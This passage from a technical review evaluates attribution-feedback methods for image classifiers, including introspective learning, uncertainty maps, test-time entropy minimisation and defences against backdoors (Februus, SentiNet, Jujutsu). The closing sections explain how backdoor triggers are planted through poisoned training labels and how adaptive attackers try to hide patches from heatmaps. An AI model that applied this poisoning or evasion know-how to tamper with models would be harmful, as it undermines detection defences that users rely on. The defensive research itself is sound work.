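The second stage gave mixed results at detecting images from outside the training distribution. Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. With a threshold on the highest class probability, the second stage reduced this share from 58.7% to 19.7% for images of textures.

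ODIN is a detector that divides the logits by a large constant before applying its threshold. With ODIN, the share for textures fell from 52.3% in the plain network to 9.3% in the second stage, but it rose from 42.2% to 51.9% for Places365, a set of scene photographs, and from 6.6% to 23.7% for LSUN, another scene dataset. These results aren't fully comparable, because the logits were divided only in the plain network. Still, the second stage did worst on natural photographs, which resemble the training images more than textures do.

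In the VisDA test, the network learns from computer-generated pictures of 12 kinds of object and then classifies real photographs. Overall accuracy rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, but accuracy fell for five of the 12 classes. It dropped from 38.1% to 19.6% on buses and from 72.7% to 46.6% on motorbikes, while accuracy on horses rose from 43.3% to 73.5%.

The second stage can strengthen the first network's biases through "confirmation bias". For sensitive uses, Prabhushankar and AlRegib therefore recommend that a person intervene between the two stages, for example by supplying an alternative for the network to evaluate, but they don't test whether this works.

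An ensemble of several separately trained networks did better than the second stage on rotated CIFAR-10 images. It reached 47% accuracy and an average log-likelihood of −2.03 (higher is better), compared with 45% and −2.97 for the second stage. The ensemble takes more compute because it has to run all its networks.

Another limit is that the second stage grows with the number of classes. The shortcut reduces the number of backward passes to one, but the second stage still needs an input for every weight in the last layer. A standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 last-layer features and 1,000 classes, which makes about two million inputs. A first hidden layer of 300 units would need 614 million weights, more than twenty times as many as the ResNet-50. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call the approach prohibitive for datasets with many classes and leave a more compact way of combining the gradients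 to future work.

### Do the controls isolate the gradients?

Prabhushankar and AlRegib trained other classifiers on the plain features $h$ to test whether extra weights explain the gain. These classifiers gave the following results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C.

| Classifier | Accuracy on plain features (%) | Accuracy on gradient features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 67.86 | 71.0 |
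| About 6,300 weights | 66.85 | 71.0 |
| Three layers | 63.61 and 64.78 | 71.4 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 66.31 | 68.76 |

The nearest-neighbour comparison trains no second-stage weights. It gives each image the most common label among the ten training images with the most similar features. The gradient features still gained 2.45 points, so extra weights can't fully explain the improvement.

The deeper networks are less convincing as controls. Both three-layer classifiers on plain features did worse than a single layer, possibly because the training settings didn't suit them. A four-layer second stage on gradient features was sensitive to these settings. It scored 66.1%, below the plain network, but exceeded 70% when Prabhushankar and AlRegib weakened the penalty on large weights. That change raised accuracy by more than the 3.51 points gained from the whole method.

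None of these controls shows whether the gradients help because they carry information about alternative classes. The second stage also receives products of features, which let even a single layer draw curved boundaries between classes. A suitable control would multiply $h$ by ten random weighted sums of the features and give the second stage the resulting 640 numbers. Scaling the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 could matter too. Scaling done separately for each image would remove differences in overall feature strength, which corruption can alter. The paper describes no such scaling for the plain features.

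Two further results suggest that the gradients add less than the headline gain. In the SimCLR experiment, accuracy rose from 70.28% to 73.32%, but SimCLR classifies by comparing features, without a classifier trained on labels. Adding an ordinary trained classifier alone raised accuracy to 72.79%, so the gradients contributed only the last 0.53 points. For three larger ResNets, they contributed 0.52 to 0.91 points.

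The gain also depends on the loss function. All nine that Prabhushankar and AlRegib tried improved on the plain network, by between 1.58 points (cross-entropy) and 3.51 points (squared error). They chose squared error because it scored highest on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark they also used for the main result, so the 3.51-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic.

Part of introspective learning's better calibration could also come from training a new classifier on frozen features. *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (2024) trains a network normally, freezes its feature layers, then resets the classification layers and retrains them on the same data. This improved several measures of calibration without using explanations, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 91.61% compared with 91.41%.

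Prabhushankar and AlRegib report only accuracy for their retrained classifiers, which leaves this possibility open. They also penalise large weights ten times as heavily in the second stage as in the first, which tends to reduce overconfidence. The plain networks had no calibration step, such as dividing the logits by a constant fitted on held-out images. The fall in calibration error may well be useful, but the experiments don't establish that the gradients are needed to achieve it.

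### Learning to predict the explanation

*IMPACTX* uses explanations to train the second stage but doesn't compute them in deployment. One branch extracts features from the image for classification, and another compresses the image into a code of 512 numbers, which a decoder uses to estimate an attribution map. The final classifier receives both the features and the code.

The target maps come from SHAP, a method that estimates each region's contribution by running the model on many partly hidden versions of the image. In the reported experiments, a trained classifier first supplies a SHAP map of the true class for each training image, at a cost of 2,000 model evaluations per map. Its feature layers then stay fixed while the other parts learn to minimise

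$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(r, \hat{r})$$

The first term is the classification loss. The second is the squared difference between the SHAP map $r$ and the reconstructed map $\hat{r}$, weighted by $\lambda$.

IMPACTX avoids Reflective-Net's label leak. Its target maps explain the true class, but the final classifier never receives them. It receives only a code computed from the image, and this code is available in the same form at test time. Because deleting SHAP and the decoder after training would not change any prediction, IMPACTX is closer to a training method than to explanation feedback.

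The experiments compared IMPACTX with a plain classifier and with an Attention Branch Network, an earlier design that learns an attention mask in an added branch. The table shows percentage accuracy on the standard test sets.

| Dataset | Network | Plain | Attention branch | IMPACTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 67.96 | 68.49 | 70.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 94.63 | 95.41 | 96.27 |
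| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B2 | 98.06 | 98.19 | 98.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 36.23 | 37.62 | 39.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet | 76.72 | 78.24 | 79.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B2 | 87.88 | 88.89 | 89.06 |
| STL-10 | LeNet-5 | 52.59 | 53.36 | 55.86 |
| STL-10 | MobileNet | 91.07 | 92.71 | 95.79 |
| STL-10 | EfficientNet-B2 | 98.76 | 98.59 | 99.00 |

IMPACTX had the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. The largest gain, 4.72 points for MobileNet on STL-10, cut errors by more than half. EfficientNet-B2, the strongest network, gained only 0.24 to 1.18 points. The table doesn't show variation between training runs, so the smallest differences are hard to judge.

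The plain classifier lacks IMPACTX's second branch, which has the same architecture as the original classifier except for its last layers. IMPACTX therefore has roughly two feature extractors where the plain classifier has one. Classification loss trains the second extractor too, so it could learn useful features without SHAP. Setting $\lambda$ to zero would remove the explanations and keep the full architecture, but *IMPACTX* reports no such run. The attention-branch results are a partial substitute, since that network also has an added branch, but its branch differs from IMPACTX's in design and size.

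The IMPACTX experiments tested neither corrupted images nor calibration, so they can't show whether IMPACTX shares the main benefits reported for introspective learning. IMPACTX has not been compared with introspective learning or Reflective-Net. No independent replication of any of the three methods appears to have been published by October 2026. The most similar recent work is the two-pass test by Lobet and Chiaromonte, which has no separately trained second stage.

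## Can acting on an attribution map lower uncertainty?

Reflective-Net and introspective learning use signals about classes, while other work explains the uncertainty itself. An uncertainty attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the predictive entropy, or to its epistemic or aleatoric component. If software can find the regions that make a model uncertain, it could blur them or give them less weight and then run the model again.

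### Explaining uncertainty instead of a class

For a single two-class network, the two kinds of map carry nearly the same information. Let $s$ be the predicted class's logit minus the other class's, so that the predicted class has probability $p = \sigma(s)$. The gradient of the entropy is then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -s\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

Since $s$ is positive, this is the gradient map for the class with its signs reversed and every pixel scaled by the same factor. Evidence against the prediction raises the entropy, so removing the "sources of uncertainty" means removing that evidence. In the four-region example, this raised confidence whether or not the answer was right.

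With more classes or several networks, the maps can differ more. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, show a cats-versus-dogs photograph in which a leash and a human hand raise the entropy. Removing those seems harmless, but other inputs that raise uncertainty can also help the prediction. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, give the example of an unusually large house. Its size makes a price prediction uncertain because the training data contain few such houses, yet size is one of the best predictors of price. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) reports this overlap in a network that corrects gyroscope readings, where the same gyroscope axis had the highest attribution for both the correction and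 its uncertainty.

Many uncertainty attribution methods start from the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty described earlier. For an ensemble of $S$ networks, in which network $s$ predicts the probabilities $g^s$, it is

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s g^s\Big)}_{\text{total } U_t} = \underbrace{U_e}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(g^s)}_{\text{aleatoric } U_a}$$

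Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the rest going to "dog". The total uncertainty is 0.61 nats, of which 0.51 is aleatoric and 0.10 epistemic.

The epistemic part misses any mistake that the networks share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that common methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty because they leave out bias. The usual ways to reduce uncertainty also fall outside a feedback loop. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) considers collecting more training data where they are scarce, adding informative features and reducing label noise. Blurring an image does none of these and can only produce another image on which the networks happen to agree.

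### UA-Backprop: from uncertainty to pixels

Hanjing Wang and colleagues introduced UA-Backprop in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. The method divides the uncertainty among the pixels in three steps.

1. **From uncertainty to class probabilities.** Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so each class gets its own term. In the two-network example, "cat" accounts for 0.029 of the epistemic uncertainty and "dog" for 0.073.

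2. **From probabilities to logits.** Within each network, the method divides each class's amount among the logits. The share passing from probability $g_j$ to logit $z_i$ is

$$c_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\big(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_i} / (g_j \tau)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_k} / (g_j \tau)\big)}$$

   where $\tau$ is a constant that the user sets. The shares sum to one, so the total stays the same. With $\tau = 0.55$, the value used for colour images, the first network assigns 0.020 to the cat logit and 0.082 to the dog logit.

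3. **From logits to pixels.** The method computes an ordinary class map $M_i^s(x)$ for every logit, scales it to sum to one, and adds the maps together, weighted by the uncertainty $U_{z_i^s}$ assigned to each logit:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \sum_i U_{z_i^s}\, M_i^s(x)$$

The main version takes its class maps from FullGrad, which combines gradients for the input with gradients for the network's bias terms. Explaining one CIFAR-10 image took 0.46 seconds, compared with 18.4 seconds for CLUE, which runs a separate search for each image.

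The pixel scores add up to the total uncertainty, but this completeness comes from the normalisation. With another value of $\tau$, the scores would be different but still add up to the same total. The scores are also all positive, so the map can't show that a region reduces uncertainty.

The result is a weighted sum of class maps. In the example, the maps for "dog", the less likely class, receive 73% of the weight across the two networks. Blurring the top pixels would therefore mainly alter regions that matter to the "dog" score. This could remove a real distraction, or it could remove the evidence that the first answer was wrong.

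### Searching for a less uncertain image

CLUE, from Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, looks for a similar input that the model finds less uncertain. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image $x_0$ into a short code $z$ and decodes it into an image $\mu(z)$. Starting from the code for the original, CLUE adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

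$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z), x_0\big)$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image, and the second is its distance from the original. The difference between the two images is the attribution map.

The generative model is needed because changing the pixels directly to lower uncertainty fails. Antorán and colleagues show that one gradient step on the pixels of an uncertain digit can act as an adversarial attack on the uncertainty estimate, producing a noisy image with low entropy.

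They also designed a test that measures more than the classifier's own confidence. They trained a second generative model on real data, sampled labelled artificial examples from it, and used it to work out what label each altered input should have. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how much the classifier's error fell. They combined this fall with the size of the alteration into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On MNIST, CLUE scored 0.26 and the single gradient step scored 0.66. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, every method scored 0.71.

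That is stronger evidence than a fall in entropy, but the label belongs to the altered image. If an ambiguous 4 turns into a clean 9, the classifier can label the new image correctly and still be wrong about the original. The generative model can also lower entropy without any search. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through a small autoencoder, the reconstructions had much lower entropy because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the unusual details. A feedback experiment that uses a generative model therefore needs plain reconstruction as a control.

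CLUE was meant to inform people. In a user study, machine-learning students who saw its examples correctly predicted whether the model would be certain about a new case 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw random examples. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to find several alternatives for the same input. Having several is useful to a person, but an automatic loop would have to pick one.

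Perez and colleagues combine this search with Integrated Gradients. They find a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty, then add up the entropy gradients along a path through the generative model from that image to the original. Because the similar image has almost zero entropy, the attributions sum to roughly the full uncertainty of the original.

But the baseline relies on the first answer being right. If the classifier reads a 4 as a 9, the map shows what stops the digit from looking like a clean 9, and removing those features would strengthen the error. CLUE's main experiments don't require the class to stay the same, so its search can move toward either digit.

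### The blurring test

Perez and colleagues also introduced the test that UA-Backprop's main results rely on. If a map finds the confusing pixels, blurring them should reduce uncertainty. Hanjing Wang and colleagues took the 500 test images with the highest epistemic uncertainty (100 for MNIST) and blurred the highest-scoring pixels in order. With $x_i$ as the image after $i$ pixels, they calculated for each image

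$$\max_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{U(x_i)}{U(x)}\right)$$

and reported the median across images. The table shows the percentage reduction when blurring at most 5% of the pixels. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Blur IG is a variant of Integrated Gradients that works through blurred copies of the image.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85.0 | 84.8 | 30.2 | 75.8 |
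| Blur IG | 51.5 | 97.1 | 31.8 | 89.6 |
| FullGrad | 86.9 | 77.2 | 27.4 | 70.9 |
| Plain gradient | 74.1 | 79.8 | 27.6 | 70.5 |
| CLUE | 87.4 | 62.8 | 14.8 | 35.2 |

Averaged over limits of 2% and 5%, UA-Backprop came first with 60.7%, ahead of Blur IG at 58.1%. But at the 5% limit, Blur IG was better on three of the four datasets.

UA-Backprop's maps identify pixels that affect the networks' disagreement. With a limit of 2%, using them reduced uncertainty by 64.8% on MNIST and 62.5% on SVHN, compared with 2.3% and 1.1% for random maps.

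The size of the reduction is harder to interpret, because the metric keeps the best step for each image. Suppose uncertainty starts at 1.0 and goes to 0.8, 0.3 and then 1.4 as the blurring proceeds. This counts as a 70% reduction, although uncertainty ended higher than it started. The median also hides images that respond badly. And for each image, the experimenters chose the blur strength between 0 and 20 that gave the lowest uncertainty. Perez and colleagues, who set one strength per task, found that too strong a blur weakened the results for every method.

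A deployed system could make the same choices, since it can measure uncertainty without knowing the label. But it would pick the version of the image on which the networks agree most, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Hanjing Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for the blurred images, so we can't tell from the test how often this happened.

Lower epistemic uncertainty also doesn't always mean a more confident prediction. Suppose two networks first give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and blurring moves both to 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.37 to zero because the networks now agree, but total entropy stays at its maximum of 0.69 because both classes are equally likely under each network. The test leaves out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring is likely to increase it.

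### The mitigation test

A second experiment did measure accuracy. To avoid favouring empty background, Hanjing Wang and colleagues used the weight

$$A(x) = (1 - M(x)) \odot M(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. They multiplied the last convolutional feature maps by $1 + \alpha A(x)$, with $\alpha = 0.2$, and retrained the classifier.

For values of $M$ between 0 and 1, the product $M(1-M)$ is at most 0.25, so no feature grows by more than 5%. The weight also increases with $M$ until $M$ reaches 0.5. The experiment first normalises $M$ with a softmax, and if the scores then sum to one, as softmax outputs normally do, at most one pixel can exceed 0.5. The rule would then, almost everywhere, strengthen the regions that contribute most to the uncertainty, although its stated purpose is to help the model ignore faulty regions.

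To limit the computation needed for the maps, the experiment used small random samples of the training data. The results are averages over five runs, and lower log loss is better.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy without map (%) | Accuracy with map (%) | Log loss without map | Log loss with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 90.78 | 91.95 | 0.358 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 31.62 | 36.48 | 1.921 | 1.768 |
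| SVHN | 2,000 | 60.64 | 65.13 | 1.569 | 1.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 12.02 | 12.12 | 4.536 | 4.326 |
| Average | | 48.77 | 51.42 | 2.096 | 1.968 |

The average accuracy gain is 2.65 percentage points. Hanjing Wang and colleagues describe it as 6%, which matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of the gain comes from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed.

With 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, UA-Backprop raised accuracy from 55.11% to 57.64%, but maps from Integrated Gradients did better, at 58.41%. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 produced no steady improvement on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed between 35.2% and 38.4% across the settings tried. A shuffled map at the same strength would be a useful control. The plain-gradient map is a partial control, and its 31.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images suggests that adding an arbitrary map isn't enough.

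The UA-Backprop experiment used precomputed attribution maps for the training samples, then evaluated the classifier on the original test data. The published description doesn't state whether the classifier also received maps for the test images. If it didn't, UA-Backprop's mitigation is a training method rather than feedback at inference.

If it did, each test image would need a forward and backward pass through the ensemble before the classifier could run. The natural baseline would then be the ensemble's own prediction, which the mitigation test doesn't include. The ensemble's training data matter in either case. The description doesn't specify whether the ensemble was trained only on the small samples. If it was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its maps could give some of that information to a classifier trained on only 1,000.

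The experiment doesn't establish a benefit at inference. It also doesn't establish lower uncertainty, since it reports neither entropy nor calibration error. The lower log loss is encouraging, but it could come from better accuracy, better calibration or both.

Later work has focused on whether uncertainty maps are reliable enough to use. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of random patches in MNIST images, expecting the patches to rank higher as sources of uncertainty. On average, the patches fell in rank in all eight combinations of map and uncertainty estimate they tested. But on a small table of wine measurements, gradient-based maps usually ranked the altered feature higher after the change. The study's maps measure how attributions vary across random versions of one network, so the results don't apply directly to UA-Backprop.

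UA-Backprop had trouble, however, with the related task of locating a patch that raised uncertainty. Hanjing Wang and colleagues pasted a patch from another image into each test image and kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. The map overlapped the patch enough to count as locating it in 28.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 12.4% of the SVHN images. No other map did better, but a system that blurred the indicated region would usually have blurred the wrong place.

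*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) assigns uncertainty to the ambiguous parts of a prompt. A system could use such a map to ask the user what an unclear phrase means, and the reply would add information that a second pass over the same prompt would not. There may not yet be a study that acts on an uncertainty map and then measures both calibration and entropy.

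### Lowering entropy without a map

Researchers have tested entropy minimisation, a form of test-time adaptation, much more thoroughly. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) applies it through the normalisation layers, which rescale features using their average and spread. Tent recalculates these statistics on each batch of test images, then adjusts the layers' scales and shifts, less than 1% of the network's weights, to reduce the average entropy of the predictions. By default, each adjustment takes effect from the next batch, so the gradient doesn't change the predictions for the images that produced it.

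Tent improves robustness to corruption without using an attribution map. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, it cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the normalisation statistics alone reached 17.3%, so entropy minimisation contributed only the last three points. On CIFAR-100-C, the new statistics reduced error from 67.2% to 42.6%, and entropy minimisation reduced it further to 37.3%. On ImageNet-C, entropy minimisation reduced error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

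Tent can improve accuracy because all the images in a batch share the adjusted weights, so a change driven by clear images can also alter the answer for an unclear one. For a single image, entropy can easily be minimised by giving all the probability to the top class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that an entropy-lowering gradient step taken directly on the logits increases the top class's lead over every other class.

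If too many of the confident predictions are wrong, Tent can make matters worse. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on SVHN's house numbers had an error rate of 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. The extreme case is collapse, in which the network assigns almost everything to one class. *CAMA* gives a simple bound for a batch in which every image already has the same top class $k^*$:

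$$\bar{p}_{k^*} \ge \exp(-\bar{H})$$

Here $\bar{p}_{k^*}$ is the average probability of that class and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. Once the average entropy falls to 0.1, the class must have an average probability of at least 0.90, whatever the images show. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, links collapse to bias present before adaptation. Collapse is more likely the further the predicted class frequencies are from the true ones.

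Calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that adapting with Tent to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise tripled calibration error, because the network became overconfident. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error also tended to rise on ImageNet-C as adapted networks became more accurate than the original. One cause could be a shortcut that *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes, in which the network makes all its logits larger. In a two-class model, multiplying a logit difference of 1 by five raises the top probability from 0.73 to 0.99 without changing the answer.

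Later methods try to prevent this. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) credits EATA, one of Tent's successors, with the finding that learning from high-entropy images can hurt performance. EATA therefore updates the network only on images whose entropy is below a threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). SHOT lowers the entropy of each prediction but raises the entropy of the batch average, which discourages the network from choosing one class for everything (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*). This safeguard suits batches with a mix of classes better than batches from a camera that sees the same kind of object all day.

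Recalculated statistics and entropy minimisation are demanding baselines for uncertainty maps. A map-based loop would have to outperform both on the same corrupted images, and the comparison would have to include calibration error. The UA-Backprop experiments include neither baseline.

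## Can attribution maps find and remove patches and backdoor triggers?

UA-Backprop's maps usually missed a pasted patch that only made the network less certain. A patch that determines the answer should be easier to find, because it affects the output much more.

Attackers can put such a region into an image in two ways. An adversarial patch is a small area, such as a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an ordinary network predict a chosen class. A backdoor trigger works only on a network that the attacker has already tampered with, usually by adding a pattern to some training images and changing their labels to the chosen class. The network then classifies normal images correctly but predicts the chosen class when the pattern appears. The trigger can look harmless, like a flower sticker on a stop sign, because the network learned during training to associate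 it with the chosen class.

Both kinds are usually universal, meaning that the same pattern works on almost any image.

### Februus: cut out the region and repaint it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) presents a feedback loop for networks that may contain a backdoor. The loop leaves the network's weights unchanged and cleans each image in four steps.

1. Software computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class.
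2. It cuts out the region where the heatmap exceeds a threshold and fills the gap with a neutral colour.
3. A generative adversarial network (GAN) repaints the gap. This is an image generator that learned by competing with networks trained to tell its output from real photographs.
4. The original classifier predicts again from the repainted image.

The heatmap doesn't show whether the highlighted region is a trigger or the object itself, which is the keep-or-remove problem described earlier. Februus therefore removes the highlighted region from every image and repaints it to limit the damage. Doan and colleagues set the threshold for each dataset to remove as much as possible while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out images.

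Februus was tested on backdoored networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and the faces of 170 people from VGGFace2. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note and a facial tattoo. Attack success is the percentage of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
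|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| Belgian signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| VGGFace2 | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

Februus almost eliminated the attacks and restored the correct answers, but accuracy on clean traffic signs dropped by about 1.5 points. On both sets of signs, the loop did better on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because the cut removes the trigger when there is one and part of the sign when there isn't.

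If the network gets every triggered image wrong without Februus, the loop raises overall accuracy on the German signs when more than about 1.7% of images contain a trigger. In the earlier two-class example, where the removed regions were not repainted, that threshold was about 28%.

The whole process added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. An independent test in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a smaller benefit and a larger loss of accuracy. Februus cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.6%, while accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.8%.

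### SentiNet: try the region on other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses a Grad-CAM map to find a suspect region, then tests whether adding that region to other images changes their predicted class. The region often covers both the trigger and part of the real object. To narrow it, SentiNet classifies separate segments of the image to find other likely classes, computes a map for each, and removes from the first map the areas it shares with these maps.

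SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many change to the suspect class. A large harmless region could also change predictions by covering the objects in those images, so SentiNet also pastes the same shape filled with random noise and measures the classifier's confidence. A region is suspicious if its contents change many predictions while the noise version leaves confidence high. SentiNet sets the boundary between normal and suspicious using only clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

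The transfer test can catch a patch that a threshold on a single map misses. In the earlier two-class example, the object contributed 1.5 to its class, and a threshold of 3 missed a patch that contributed 2.9. Suppose we paste each region into an empty corner of another image, whose contents favor the opposite class by 1.7. The object reduces that lead to 0.2, so the prediction stays the same. The patch puts the opposite class 1.2 behind, so the prediction changes and the test catches the patch.

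In this simple model, a patch weak enough to pass the test would also be too weak to change the original prediction, but real networks don't simply add up contributions. A patch made for one image might work only on that image, and Chou and colleagues leave such patches to future work.

SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks on a backdoored face recogniser, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. It also detected 333 of 338 attacks on ImageNet photographs, using an adversarial patch that covered about a quarter of the image, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. It did worse on a road-sign detector, finding 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 13.1% of clean images. Chou and colleagues think this is because the road-sign detector's heatmap is coarser, so its regions are more likely to include unrelated parts of the sign.

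They also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The patch fooled the unprotected network in all 541 frames where it appeared, and SentiNet detected it in 93.7% of them.

SentiNet only detects attacks, so the system still needs another way to get the right answer. It would also be too slow for a self-driving car. Chou and colleagues report a running time of about 2.5 seconds per image, while Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds.

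### Jujutsu: test first, then repaint

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) combines a transfer test with repainting. It computes its map with SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over several noisy copies of the image. It then blurs the map so that a dense cluster of high scores outweighs a single high-scoring pixel, and draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the peak.

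Jujutsu pastes the contents of the box into the least important area of two other images. If the classifier then assigns both images the same class as the original, Jujutsu treats the box as an attack and repaints it with a GAN. The classifier's prediction for the repainted image becomes the final prediction. If it matches the original prediction, Jujutsu no longer flags the image as an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after the whole box is masked, with or without repainting. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

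| Dataset | Attacks detected | False alarms | Accuracy, masked only | Accuracy, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.89 | 1.74 | 75.24 | 77.47 |
| ImageNette | 99.70 | 0.91 | 94.19 | 95.51 |
| CelebA | 87.79 | 0.00 | 48.12 | 64.56 |
| Places365 | 99.06 | 0.20 | 75.12 | 81.39 |

These accuracies aren't comparable with ordinary test accuracy, because Chen and colleagues define attacked images as those the network classified correctly before the patch was added. This is why the ImageNet figure can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 74.17%. Jujutsu failed to recover the correct answer for about 23% of the attacked ImageNet images.

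The patch destroys the pixels beneath it, so the GAN can only repaint the area with a plausible replacement based on what it learned from other photographs. On average, repainting raised accuracy by 6.6 points over masking alone, with the largest gain on faces. But faces also had the lowest final accuracy, because a plausible face may not look like the right person.

Repainting can also make results worse when part of the patch remains unmasked. With a quarter of the box masked, masking alone did better than masking and repainting on all four datasets. The remaining patch pixels gave the GAN misleading context.

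Some patches aim for any wrong answer instead of a chosen class, so they may not produce the same class on other images. For these patches, Chen and colleagues dropped the transfer test and repainted the suspect region in every image. They recovered the right answer for 55.15% of attacked images, but without the test, false alarms rose to 44%.

PatchGuard, a defence that limits how much of the image each internal feature can depend on, correctly classified 11.7% of attacked ImageNet images in the same comparison. That figure is a proven lower bound, whereas Jujutsu's 77.47% was measured only on the attacks Chen and colleagues tried. Jujutsu's detection stage took 346 milliseconds, about 62 times as long as an ordinary prediction, with most of it spent computing the map.

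### Large, multiple and spread-out triggers

A larger trigger is usually easy to find, but it leaves less of the image from which to reconstruct the covered part. In tests of Februus on German traffic signs, a trigger covering a quarter of the image succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repainting, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the GAN had to fill in so much of the sign.

SentiNet also has trouble with large patches. A pasted region that covers most of the object in another image lowers the classifier's confidence even when it contains only noise, so a large patch looks like a large harmless object. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could escape detection while still fooling the classifier about 90% of the time.

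The defenses handled several separate regions in most tests. SentiNet located both patches in 97.4% of images with two, and Februus reduced the success rate of a trigger split into pieces from 100% to 0.32%. To handle several patches, Jujutsu repeats its loop until the suspect region no longer changes the predictions for other images. Unlike the repeated masking discussed earlier, this stopping rule uses evidence from outside the image. Jujutsu detected over 96% of attacks with either two or three patches, but it recovered 73.11% of the images with two and only 46.98% of those with three.

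Some backdoors respond to a trigger only on images from certain classes. Februus was less effective against these, reducing attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have reduced it further by removing larger regions, but this would have lowered accuracy.

Cutting out a region works poorly when a faint trigger is spread across the whole image. *HaS-Nets* (2020) points out that the heatmap then highlights much of the image, leaving the GAN too little to reconstruct what was removed. It also describes a backdoor that evaded Februus on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, because removing part of the trigger activated what remained.

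### Attackers who know the defence

A patch has to influence the prediction to succeed, and the attribution map is supposed to measure that influence, so hiding the patch from the map should weaken the attack. The first tests of all three methods supported this argument.

Chou and colleagues optimised patches to fool the classifier and avoid the Grad-CAM region. At the best balance between these aims, only about 10% of the patches did both. Doan and colleagues trained backdoored networks to keep the heatmap away from the trigger. As they strengthened this requirement, accuracy and attack success fell, and the networks' average confidence dropped below 20%. In Jujutsu's tests, attackers who tried to suppress the patch's scores succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, down from 99%.

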